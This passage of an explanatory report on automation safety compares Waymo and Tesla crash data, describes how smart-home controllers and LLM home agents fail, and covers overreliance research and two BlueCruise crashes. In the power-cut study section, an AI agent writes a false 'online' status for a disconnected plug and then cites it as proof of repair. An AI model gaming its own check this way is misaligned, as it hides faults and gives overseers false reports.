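The share of recalled cars repaired is a reasonable measure of success when the fault is in a part such as a cracked brake hose, because a mechanic can fit a sound one and inspect it. In a software recall, that share shows only how many cars received the update. Waymo had updated every car covered by its school-bus recall before it filed the recall, but the cars continued to pass school buses.

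Better evidence would compare the number of illegal passes with the number of times a car met a stopped bus. NHTSA said in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo a week before the recall filing, that it would seek to identify similar incidents. That would help count the illegal passes, but the number of encounters matters just as much, because ten encounters, for example, would hardly test a car.

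Under a common statistical rule of thumb, if a car has no failures in *n* independent encounters, its true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an illegal pass. A fleet of this size could probably have that many encounters in a school term, but they would happen around children. Simulations and closed-track tests can provide some of the evidence first, though the validation Waymo did before installing its school-bus fix wasn't enough.

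The freeway fix had a similar history. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the spring and began installing new software on June 16. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, and every car had the software by June 29. CarScoops reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9, all without collisions or injuries.

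The last three were on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets. It was the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

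Waymo's temporary remedy in the latest recall is to keep its cars off freeways. This makes trips longer for passengers, but the remedy is easy to check because a car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Investigations can show how a system fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it crashes. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into crashes where it suspected that Tesla's driver assistance was in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes. We can't calculate the risk from these numbers without knowing how far the cars drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats incident reports as a form of surveillance, and studies that account for distance as stronger evidence for comparisons.

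The largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
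|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers make several adjustments to bring the two closer together:

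- They count only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.
- They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
- They raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

The adjustment for geography matters because the choice of benchmark could change the result considerably. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be 90% below the San Francisco benchmark and 66% below the Phoenix one.

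Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report minor injuries that a human driver might never mention to the police. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments because it has no good estimate of how many of those crashes go unreported.

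The serious-injury figure depends on very few Waymo crashes. A reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies that Waymo had three when the benchmark predicted about 58. A fleet with a long-run average of almost nine could have had only three by chance. Even then, its rate would be about 85% below the human benchmark, if the benchmark is right. Deaths are rarer still, and these figures don't include a separate rate for them.

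### Can we trust Waymo's figures?

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its researchers developed the benchmarks. They have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lists the crash reports it used so that others can check the counts. The mileage is harder to check because Waymo supplies it.

The findings have been fairly stable as the evidence has grown. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. The current figure, after 38 times as many miles, is 82%. The earlier study found a smaller reduction, 55%, in all police-reported crashes.

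Insurance claims offer a different kind of check because they don't depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers in general. They found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

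That study also found that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features. This comparison matters because the average human driver may be in an old car without automatic emergency braking, so part of Waymo's advantage over the average driver could come from having newer vehicles. Swiss Re is a separate company, but it did the study with Waymo, so the evidence is only partly independent.

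According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also objected that Waymo operates only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance. Its figures cannot show how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain road. They also don't settle how safe the cars are on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

The comparison also counts a crash only if something hits the Waymo car while it is in traffic. If a Waymo swerved and caused two other cars to collide but touched neither, that crash would not count. Waymo leaves out such cases because police data do not list an untouched car as part of a crash, so the human benchmark has the same gap. But if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do, the comparison would not show it.

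Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to the human benchmark varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 predicted from the benchmark. It had 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another, only 48% fewer than the predicted 169. These rear-end crashes made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

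Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 crashes could include some where a human driver was following too closely and others where the driver did not expect a Waymo to brake. The published totals don't separate the two. This matters because needless stops are one of the failures most likely to be overlooked when another driver appears to be at fault.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is probably real on ordinary city streets in these five areas. The human benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate it, and none of the known problems seems nearly that large. But crash rates leave out lawbreaking that doesn't cause a collision, as in the school-bus recall and the freeway incidents. A car that passes a school bus while a child is crossing still puts that child at serious risk.

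### What we know about partial automation

The evidence for partial automation is much less favourable. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research organisation, and its sister institute published studies of Nissan and BMW cars. The studies found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. The Insurance Institute's president, David Harkey, compared the technology to conveniences such as heated seats.

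Studies of whether partial automation reduces crashes have to separate its effect from that of other equipment that comes with it. A car that can steer itself on the highway usually also has automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the driver has switched on the automated steering. If those cars crash less often than older models, the braking may be the reason. Insurance data also generally show which features a car has, but not whether the driver was using them when it crashed.

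Tesla publishes its own figures for the average distance between crashes in cars using its driver assistance, and compares them with a US average. The figures have the advantage of covering actual use, since Tesla's cars record when the software is on. But critics have raised several objections to the comparison.

Crash rates can make driver assistance look safer than it is because people use it more on some roads than others. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles elsewhere, and that driver assistance makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of assisted miles are on highways, the assisted cars will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of all driving is on highways, the average for all cars will be 3.1, so the assisted cars will look 58% safer.

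Tesla's cars are also newer than the average American car, and their owners may differ from other drivers in age and income. A company's cars will look safer than they are if it counts only crashes that deploy an airbag but takes its national average from all police-reported crashes. Separating highways from other roads and comparing Teslas with other Teslas would remove some of these biases, but drivers would still choose when to use the system, and they may switch it off in the most difficult places.

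It is sometimes unclear whether a crash belongs in the count. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driving assistance system was engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph. If Elluswamy is right, the crash belongs in a count of crashes that happened shortly after the software had been in use, but not in a count of crashes the software caused.

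### Why the two rates are not comparable

Suppose Waymo and Tesla solved all these problems and published perfectly matched figures. Their crash rates would still measure different things.

A driverless car's crash rate reflects the company's whole service, including the software, the remote workers who help it, and the company's decisions about when to keep the cars off the road. If the software makes a dangerous mistake, there is no driver in the car to correct it.

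A supervised car's rate measures the software and the driver together. In its simplest form, and leaving aside crashes that other people cause or that the driver causes by intervening badly:

crashes per mile = dangerous software errors per mile × share of errors that the driver fails to correct

If software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99 errors out of 100, the two together crash once every million miles. If the driver stops watching, or the company removes the driver, the same software crashes once every 10,000 miles. Software that is ten times better, making an error every 100,000 miles, also crashes once every million miles if its driver is less attentive and corrects only nine errors out of ten.

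A supervised system may have a low crash rate because drivers are good at catching its mistakes, so the rate does not show that the software could drive alone. In the fatal BlueCruise crashes, however, neither the system nor the driver prevented the collision.

For the same reason, improving the software may prevent fewer crashes than its makers expect. If errors become ten times rarer but drivers become ten times more likely to miss the ones that remain, the crash rate will not change.

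## How home controllers fail

Hardly anyone supervises a house, so a problem may exist for hours before a resident notices a cold room or a lamp that won't turn on. Often every device works, and the cause may be two conflicting rules, a learned routine that no longer fits, a remote server outage, or a language model that misread a request.

### Sensible rules that clash

Suppose a house has two rules. One unlocks the front door when the smoke detector's reading changes from "clear" to "smoke", so that people can get out and firefighters can get in. The other locks the door at 11 p.m.

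At 10.56 p.m., a pan catches fire. The smoke detector's reading changes, and the smoke rule unlocks the door. Four minutes later, the bedtime rule locks it again. The kitchen is still full of smoke, but the smoke rule runs only when the reading changes, and the reading has not changed since 10.56. The door stays locked until someone turns the latch by hand.

If the fire starts at 11.04 instead, the door unlocks and stays unlocked. The rules conflict only when smoke starts before 11 and continues past it, so an owner who tests the smoke rule in the afternoon will find nothing wrong.

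A sturdier approach than patching individual rules is to write down what must always hold ("while there is smoke, the door is unlocked") and have the software block any command that would break it. If the bedtime rule is instead changed so that it doesn't run when there is smoke, and the smoke clears at 11.20, nothing locks the door and the house stays open all night. A third rule could lock the door once the air is clear, but it might also lock out a family standing in the garden.

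A house with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of rules that could conflict, which is 45 for ten rules and 780 for forty, although most pairs are unrelated. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on 267 apps for Samsung's SmartThings system, which sorted conflicts by what the apps had in common. Two apps may control the same device, such as a lock, read the same variable, such as whether the house is in "away" mode, or act on the same physical medium. For example, a heater and an open window both change the air temperature, although the heater's rule may not mention the window.

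Li and colleagues tested ten household rules in a simulated room with seven devices and real outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023. Software checked for rule violations every minute. They ran the simulation first without people and then with residents played by a language model. Every 30 minutes, the model received the time and the sensor readings and chose which devices to switch on.

Without residents, violations were rare and involved only four of the ten rules. Having residents increased violations of all ten to varying degrees. The rules most at risk of being broken required the temperature and humidity to stay within range and the window to be closed when nobody was home.

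This is decent evidence that rules that seem safe as written can fail once people press buttons, but the size of the effect means little. The models (two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2) are old, and their mistakes may not resemble a person's. One sample answer that Li and colleagues gave the models to imitate puts the room at 0°C in one sentence and at 16°C in another. The simulation also left out smoke, so it could not have revealed the locked door.

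One rule in the study shows how easily a rule can be miswritten. Its description in words turns the heater off when the room is warm *and* nobody is home, but the formula that the software checks has *or* instead of *and*. A controller that followed this formula would leave an empty house unheated in January, and its pipes could freeze.

In the room without residents, rule violations were also more common in cold weather, and Li and colleagues concluded that a home that is safe for part of the year may not be safe all year.

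### Habits that no longer fit

A learning thermostat records the settings people choose but not their reasons. Suppose a woman turns the heating down to 15°C at 8 a.m. every weekday because she is leaving for work. After a couple of weeks, the thermostat does it for her. If she then breaks a hip and spends February at home, the thermostat still turns the heating down at 8 a.m.

She can turn the heating up, and the thermostat will learn from that, though perhaps slowly. Suppose it sets each morning's temperature to the average of her last ten weekday choices. If she chooses 21°C every day, the automatic setting will be only 16.8°C after three days and will take two working weeks to reach 21°C. A thermostat that averaged two days would adapt by the third morning, but a single day at home with a cold would then push the setting up to 18°C for the next two workdays. Any compromise the designer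 chooses will suit some people badly.

People who are confused, very ill or very young may not correct the setting, and the software counts no correction as approval. An occupancy sensor helps if it detects that someone is home, but a simple motion sensor can miss a person lying still in bed.

A home agent made a similar mistake in an experiment in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026). An automatic optimiser had added an instruction not to charge the electric car while the car was powering the house, which is correct during a power cut. When the electricity came back, the agent kept applying the instruction and left the car uncharged, reasoning that "normal = not charging". Because the instruction came from an optimiser rather than a resident's habits, this is only indirect evidence about learning thermostats.

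### When a remote service stops

Many household devices do not process commands themselves. Bonnett (2026) explains in *The Big Problem With Smart Home Devices That Depend On Cloud Servers* that the device sends a request over the internet to a company's server, which processes it and sends back an instruction. If the server is down, a lamp won't respond even if the lamp, the speaker and the home's Wi-Fi are all working. This is a common-mode failure because it affects every home that relies on the server at the same time.

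The best-documented case began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, when part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, failed in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the end as 2.20 p.m. the next day, more than 14 hours later. The trigger, according to InfoQ (2025), was a hidden defect in the automated system that managed an Amazon database's DNS records. Software uses DNS records to look up network addresses, so other programs could no longer find the database.

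During an AWS outage, Amazon's Alexa failed to turn off the lights when people asked it to, as Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite* reported. According to TechRadar (2025), some users said they "had to turn the lights off manually" and could not set their alarms. Owners of Ring doorbell cameras also reported failures, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

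Some products had no manual fallback comparable to a lamp's wall switch. Eight Sleep sells internet-connected beds that heat, cool and tilt, starting at $2,000. TweakTown's *No offline mode?* reports that the beds could not be adjusted offline, so some overheated and others got stuck at an angle. One owner complained of "sleeping in a sauna", according to TechRadar's *Smart bed owners experience AWS outage nightmare*. The company's chief executive soon said it had made changes to prevent a repeat.

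Local control was less dependable than some people had assumed. In *Is SmartThings having issues?* (2025), a thread on a SmartThings user forum, one person asked why an Amazon fault would affect "locally controlled devices" and said many were reporting the wrong status. Another said that only a few local routines still worked. Forum posts can't show how common this was. Some effects outlasted the outage. In mid-November, Sonos' *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025) still warned owners that their speakers might have lost their connection to Alexa and explained how to restore it.

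Google had its own outage on the night of August 17, 2026. Speakers did not respond to voice commands, and smart displays froze on blank screens. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* that the phone app could still control devices and that the trouble lasted about 12 hours for some users. Scheduled routines also failed, according to Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive*. Some owners restarted their routers or reset their devices to factory settings, but this often did not help because the fault was not in the house.

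Smaller faults in Google's service were common that year:

- In July, some people could not adjust their Nest thermostats by voice, though the app still worked. The speaker at least told them that it couldn't reach the thermostat, as McNeal (2026), in *Google Home users lose hands-free control of Nest Thermostats*, reported.
- In August, some devices ignored requests such as "set an alarm for 8:30 AM" for several days, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm*.
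- In October, a bug stopped people changing the colour of lights from several manufacturers, as described by Gangwar (2026), in *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you*.

People soon notice when a smart speaker stops responding, but a routine that should switch off a heater at 2 a.m. can fail unnoticed because nobody is awake to check.

Owners can reduce their dependence on servers. Fingas (2026) notes in *How to keep your smart home running* that some products communicate through their own hub in the house and work without the internet. Owners can check whether theirs do by disconnecting the internet for an evening. A device that depends on a company's servers can become permanently useless if the company goes bankrupt or stops paying for them, as Bonnett points out.

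### Commands the house cannot carry out, and commands nobody wanted

Home agents can fail even when every server is running. In *TRAIL*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) distinguish invalid actions from misread requests. An invalid action is a command that the house can't carry out because the device doesn't exist or the setting is out of range. An agent that misreads a request may issue a command that the house can carry out but the resident didn't want.

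One example uses three sizes of a small language model, Qwen2.5, to control a home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock. When asked to set the balcony light to 150%, the smallest model issued a command for 150%. Software can block that command by checking it against the light's range of 0 to 100. When asked to "turn off the light", all three models turned off the living-room light, even though the balcony had one too. A device check would not block this command, because the living-room light exists and can be turned off.

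A device check compares a command with a list of what the house can do. It has no information about what the resident meant. The simulated homes in Masood and colleagues' main tests had about 140 possible actions each. If a request calls for one of those actions, a device check would also allow all the wrong ones.

Models also turned impossible requests into valid commands. The largest model responded to the request to set the light to 150% by setting it to 100%. When asked for a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist, the smallest model set the living-room thermostat to 24°C. The models should have refused both requests, but a device check would have passed both commands.

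Masood and colleagues built a system called Trail to deal with both problems. Trail picks a room, then a device, then an operation, each from a list of what the home actually contains, so it can't name a missing device. It also estimates how likely each choice is to be right and multiplies the three probabilities:

confidence = P(room) × P(device, given the room) × P(operation, given both)

Trail refuses to act if the product of the probabilities is below 0.27. For example, it acts when the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which give 0.65, but refuses when all three are 0.6, which gives 0.22.

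But Trail chooses the number for a setting only after it has passed this test, so the test does not cover the number. Asked to make a 21°C room "a bit warmer", it set the thermostat to 26°C instead of the expected 22°C. It may well have been confident about the room, the thermostat and the operation, and the range limit did not prevent the mistake because the thermostat accepts any setting from 16 to 30°C.

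On familiar homes, Trail was right 86.2% of the time, slightly below the 89.7% of a specially trained ordinary model of the same size. After Masood and colleagues changed the homes or how they were described, Trail scored 85.3% and the ordinary model 69.8%. Trail's accuracy also depended on how requests were worded. It was 99.4% when requests kept the benchmark's original wording, which nearly always names the room, the device and the setting. It fell to 88.5% when people's everyday phrasing gave the same details, and to 70.3% when a request stated only a goal, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen". Unnecessary refusals also count as errors, so the 29.7% of goal-only requests that Trail got wrong did not all lead to unwanted commands.

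More refusals can make an agent less useful. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first reviews each request and also checks that the room, the device and its capability all exist. It rejected 87% of invalid single requests, compared with 14% for a baseline model, but it correctly carried out only 50% of valid single requests, compared with the baseline's 67%. In one of the paper's examples, a different agent was asked to adjust a dehumidifier in the store room of a home that had no store room, and it adjusted the one in the study instead.

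Most of the improvement in rejections probably came from the rest of the system's design, not from the initial review that Jin and colleagues credit. In their follow-up test on a smaller set of tasks, the system rejected 83% of invalid single requests without the review and 89% with it.

### A simulated power cut

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave home agents the much harder job of looking after a house before, during and after a power cut. The agents ran in a working copy of Home Assistant with more than 90 tools and simulated devices. Before the cut, an agent was supposed to charge the electric car, whose battery would then power the house. During the cut, it had to keep critical devices running, such as heating or a breathing machine, and leave the car at least 30% charged in case the residents had to evacuate. Afterwards, it had to restore every device to its earlier state.

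They tested nine models with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and none. They ran each combination with 15 random seeds, which set the car's initial charge, the device faults and the delays before devices reconnected. They then repeated every run with a version of their instructions that an optimiser had rewritten, for a total of 810 runs. All the runs took place in one test home.

The table gives averages over the three warning periods, in per cent. In each cell, the left figure is for the original instructions and the right figure is for the rewritten ones.

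| Model | Critical demand met | Car battery left | Device status correct | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 96 → 85 | 16 → 20 | 99 → 98 | 81 → 89 |
| gpt-5-nano | 93 → 89 | 6 → 8 | 39 → 50 | 20 → 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 → 87 | 7 → 15 | 86 → 76 | 56 → 29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 → 94 | 7 → 7 | 75 → 70 | 37 → 4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 93 → 77 | 15 → 20 | 97 → 97 | 96 → 94 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 84 → 62 | 20 → 28 | 99 → 95 | 94 → 94 |
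| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 93 → 94 | 9 → 14 | 70 → 82 | 76 → 72 |
| gemma-4-31b | 96 → 88 | 8 → 18 | 84 → 90 | 82 → 85 |
| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 93 → 91 | 7 → 8 | 67 → 63 | 30 → 23 |

The best models, deepseek-v4.1-flash and qwen3.8-27b, fixed well over 90% of the faults. But no model kept an average of 30% charge in the car. That may be too much to ask without warning, when there was no time to charge it. With four hours' notice and the original instructions, three of the nine models averaged more than 30%.

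For six models, the rewritten instructions left more charge in the car but met less of the critical demand. The study marks only these changes as statistically clear. A resident who needs a breathing machine and a family fleeing a wildfire would want different balances between the two, but the optimiser shifted the balance without information about either household's needs.

The records of individual runs are more worrying than the averages. One agent received an alert about the coming power cut and started writing a software bug report. Another switched off the fridge, even though it was on the list of critical devices.

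The most troubling error involved a smart TV's plug that did not reconnect after the power returned. Devices in this home reported their status through a messaging system, and the agent, gpt-5-mini, could send messages through it too. While trying to fix the plug, the agent sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online". It then looked up the status, found "online", and took this as proof that the repair had worked, although the plug was still disconnected.

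A home agent normally checks its work by reading back the result. Here, the agent had written the result itself, so the check was worthless. The agent had also hidden a fault that Home Assistant had correctly displayed. This hardly matters for a TV plug, but if it happened to a medical device or a security camera, every rule that relied on the device's status would be using false information. One way to prevent this is to bar agents from writing to the status channel, so that only the device can report that it is back.

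Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose mostly open models because these could run inside a house when the internet is down. Larger commercial models might do better, but an agent that needs a remote server may be unavailable in this kind of emergency.

In an earlier study of agent resilience, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used 25 test cases drawn from ten kinds of trouble, including life safety, failed cloud services and sensors that disagree. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of an agent's commands that were right with the share of the necessary commands it gave. Scores ranged from 33% to 49%, compared with up to 90% for ordinary requests involving several devices. With so few cases, the margins of error were mostly 8 to 10 points either way, too wide to rank the better models. The gap between everyday tasks and emergencies is much larger than that, which suggests that an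 agent that has handled the lights well for months may still do badly in a crisis.

### Which failures can threaten life

Home controller failures are dangerous mainly when they affect heating, cooling, smoke alarms, exits or the power supply to medical equipment, whereas a fault such as a light that won't turn blue is a nuisance.

The harm a failure causes depends as much on who is at home as on the device. A healthy adult can get out of an overheated bed, but someone who needs help getting up may have to stay in it. Most people who miss an alarm are late for work, but a few miss a dose of medicine. If the house gets cold, most people have time to turn on the heating by hand, but a baby or a frail person asleep in a cold bedroom may not be able to.

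A smoke alarm with its own sensor and battery can sound without a server, but phone alerts usually need one, and so might a flashing light that warns a deaf resident. A false status would be even worse, because nobody would have a reason to replace a dead alarm that appears as "online".

When a home controller fails to unlock a door, the danger depends on which side of the door people are on. The Daily Beast's *Massive Google Outage Turned Smart Homes Into Zombies* reported that during an earlier four-hour Google outage, a man who was away from home could not unlock his door for guests. That was only awkward, but the same fault could be fatal for someone who has collapsed inside if a neighbour trying to reach them has no ordinary key.

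There is very little data on injuries caused by home controllers. The outage reports describe discomfort and inconvenience, and the experiments used simulated devices, which could not have injured anyone. To calculate an injury rate, researchers would need to count the people hurt and the hours that home controllers were running, as they count crashes and miles for cars. Counting the injuries alone would be difficult, since a doctor who treats an elderly patient for hypothermia has little reason to ask what was controlling the thermostat.

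## Overreliance: why people stop watching a system that usually works

Most residents never check whether their thermostat worked correctly, and this usually does no harm. A partially automated car, however, is safe only if someone notices its errors within seconds. Months of trouble-free use still encourage drivers to stop watching, just as they encourage residents to stop checking.

### Trust and reliance

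*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust roughly as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the job or acting on its output. People can have one without the other. A test driver may trust the software and still watch the road constantly. A man who can't reach his door bolt may rely on a smart lock he distrusts because he has no other way to lock up.

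How much reliance a system warrants, and so where overreliance begins, depends on the stakes as well as the failure rate. As a rough test, checking is worthwhile when:

chance of a failure × harm if nobody catches it > cost of checking

Watching the road takes very little effort, and a missed error could kill someone, so a driver should keep watching even if the car makes a dangerous error only once in 10,000 miles. If a thermostat fails once a month, checking it every day may not be worthwhile in May, but it would be in January with a newborn in the house.

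Complacency and automation bias are two ways of relying too much on an automated system. Complacency means checking the system too rarely, typically because it has been working well. Automation bias means giving its output, or lack of output, too much weight relative to other evidence. A driver is complacent if he misses a stopped car because he is reading a message. He shows automation bias if he sees the car but waits to act because his own car hasn't reacted.

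The NTSB does not separate the terms this way. It describes overreliance as using automation in situations it was not designed for or without monitoring it properly, and notes that people sometimes call this misuse or automation bias.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators in a control room supervised an automated process. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

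1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The operator's main jobs become watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
3. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.
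4. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching may have become a poor controller.
5. The operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which makes the task harder than normal. It also requires an understanding of what the process is doing at that moment, and this takes time to build up.

Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the human operator's problems worse instead of removing them. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

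Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

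The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse at catching malfunctions the routine missed. When participants only had to monitor, they did it well, whatever the routine's reliability.

This suggests that complacency comes largely from competing tasks. People moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it, which is sensible until the automation fails. Bainbridge's second premise is also too strong for sessions of this length, since people coped with half an hour of monitoring when they had no other task.

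In a 1997 follow-up, the same three researchers moved the automated task from the edge of the screen to the centre. The 12 participants, none of them pilots, still monitored it poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. The study was small, but it suggests that people may miss things even when they are directly in front of them.

### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

At 9.48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mustang Mach-E, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The speed limit was 70 mph, and a Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane.

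The road was straight, dry and lit, and the NTSB calculated that the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead had come upon it 5 to 15 seconds before the crash and changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

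The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car sounded two alerts because he was looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead. The car recorded no stronger alert, so he must have looked up soon afterwards, but he then went back to the screen. He told the police he saw "a black thing, and that's about all."

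The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. This may help explain why he had stopped, though the NTSB could not establish the reason. Alcohol does not explain why the Ford hit the Honda. Police checked the Ford's driver at the scene and found no sign of intoxication.

### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

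Eight days later, at 3.16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise in another Mach-E on Interstate 95, in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help.

The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, killing the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out. The Ford's driver had minor injuries. Again, neither she nor the car braked or steered.

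The car's log covers the two seconds before impact. The combined radar and camera data registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the crash, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Two seconds before impact, the driver-facing camera recorded her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show she was not calling or texting, but they would not show whether she was using an app. She too had received an alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash.

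She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. At her speed, the road's shape allowed a clear view of the stopped vehicles for about five seconds, and a car ahead that swerved around them may have hidden them for part of that time. At 45 mph she would have had almost eight seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin an evasive manoeuvre.

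### How a driver can look away without an alert

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to assess whether a driver is paying attention and to issue alerts. In the 2022 Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds in a row, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows to about 6 mph or stops.

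The five-second timer is flawed because any look at the road that lasts at least 0.2 seconds normally resets it.

The driver spent four of the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash looking at the screen. He looked at it three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives the road total as 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to 1.) The car gave no alert during this time because no single look away from the road came near five seconds. The software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

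A driver could watch the road even less than this without getting an alert. Suppose someone alternates between looking at a screen for 4.6 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds. They repeat this 12.5 times a minute, so they watch the road for a total of 2.5 seconds per minute. At 75 mph, the car travels about 150 metres during each look away.

A glance of 0.2 seconds is rarely enough to understand a traffic scene, especially when the driver expects an empty road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed driving scenes and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. In a 2019 experiment, half the scenes contained a hazard, and people could reach 80% accuracy with views of less than half a second. Highway driving at night is much closer to the 1% condition, particularly if the car has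 handled everything so far.

The Philadelphia crash revealed a different flaw. For the full five seconds before impact, the software recorded the driver as looking at the road, this time with high confidence. NTSB investigators later had a driver of similar height sit in the same model of car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software classified this as looking through the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera points at the driver's face, so it does not capture an object between the wheel and the windshield.

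Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, now sets stricter requirements for cars that want its top ratings:

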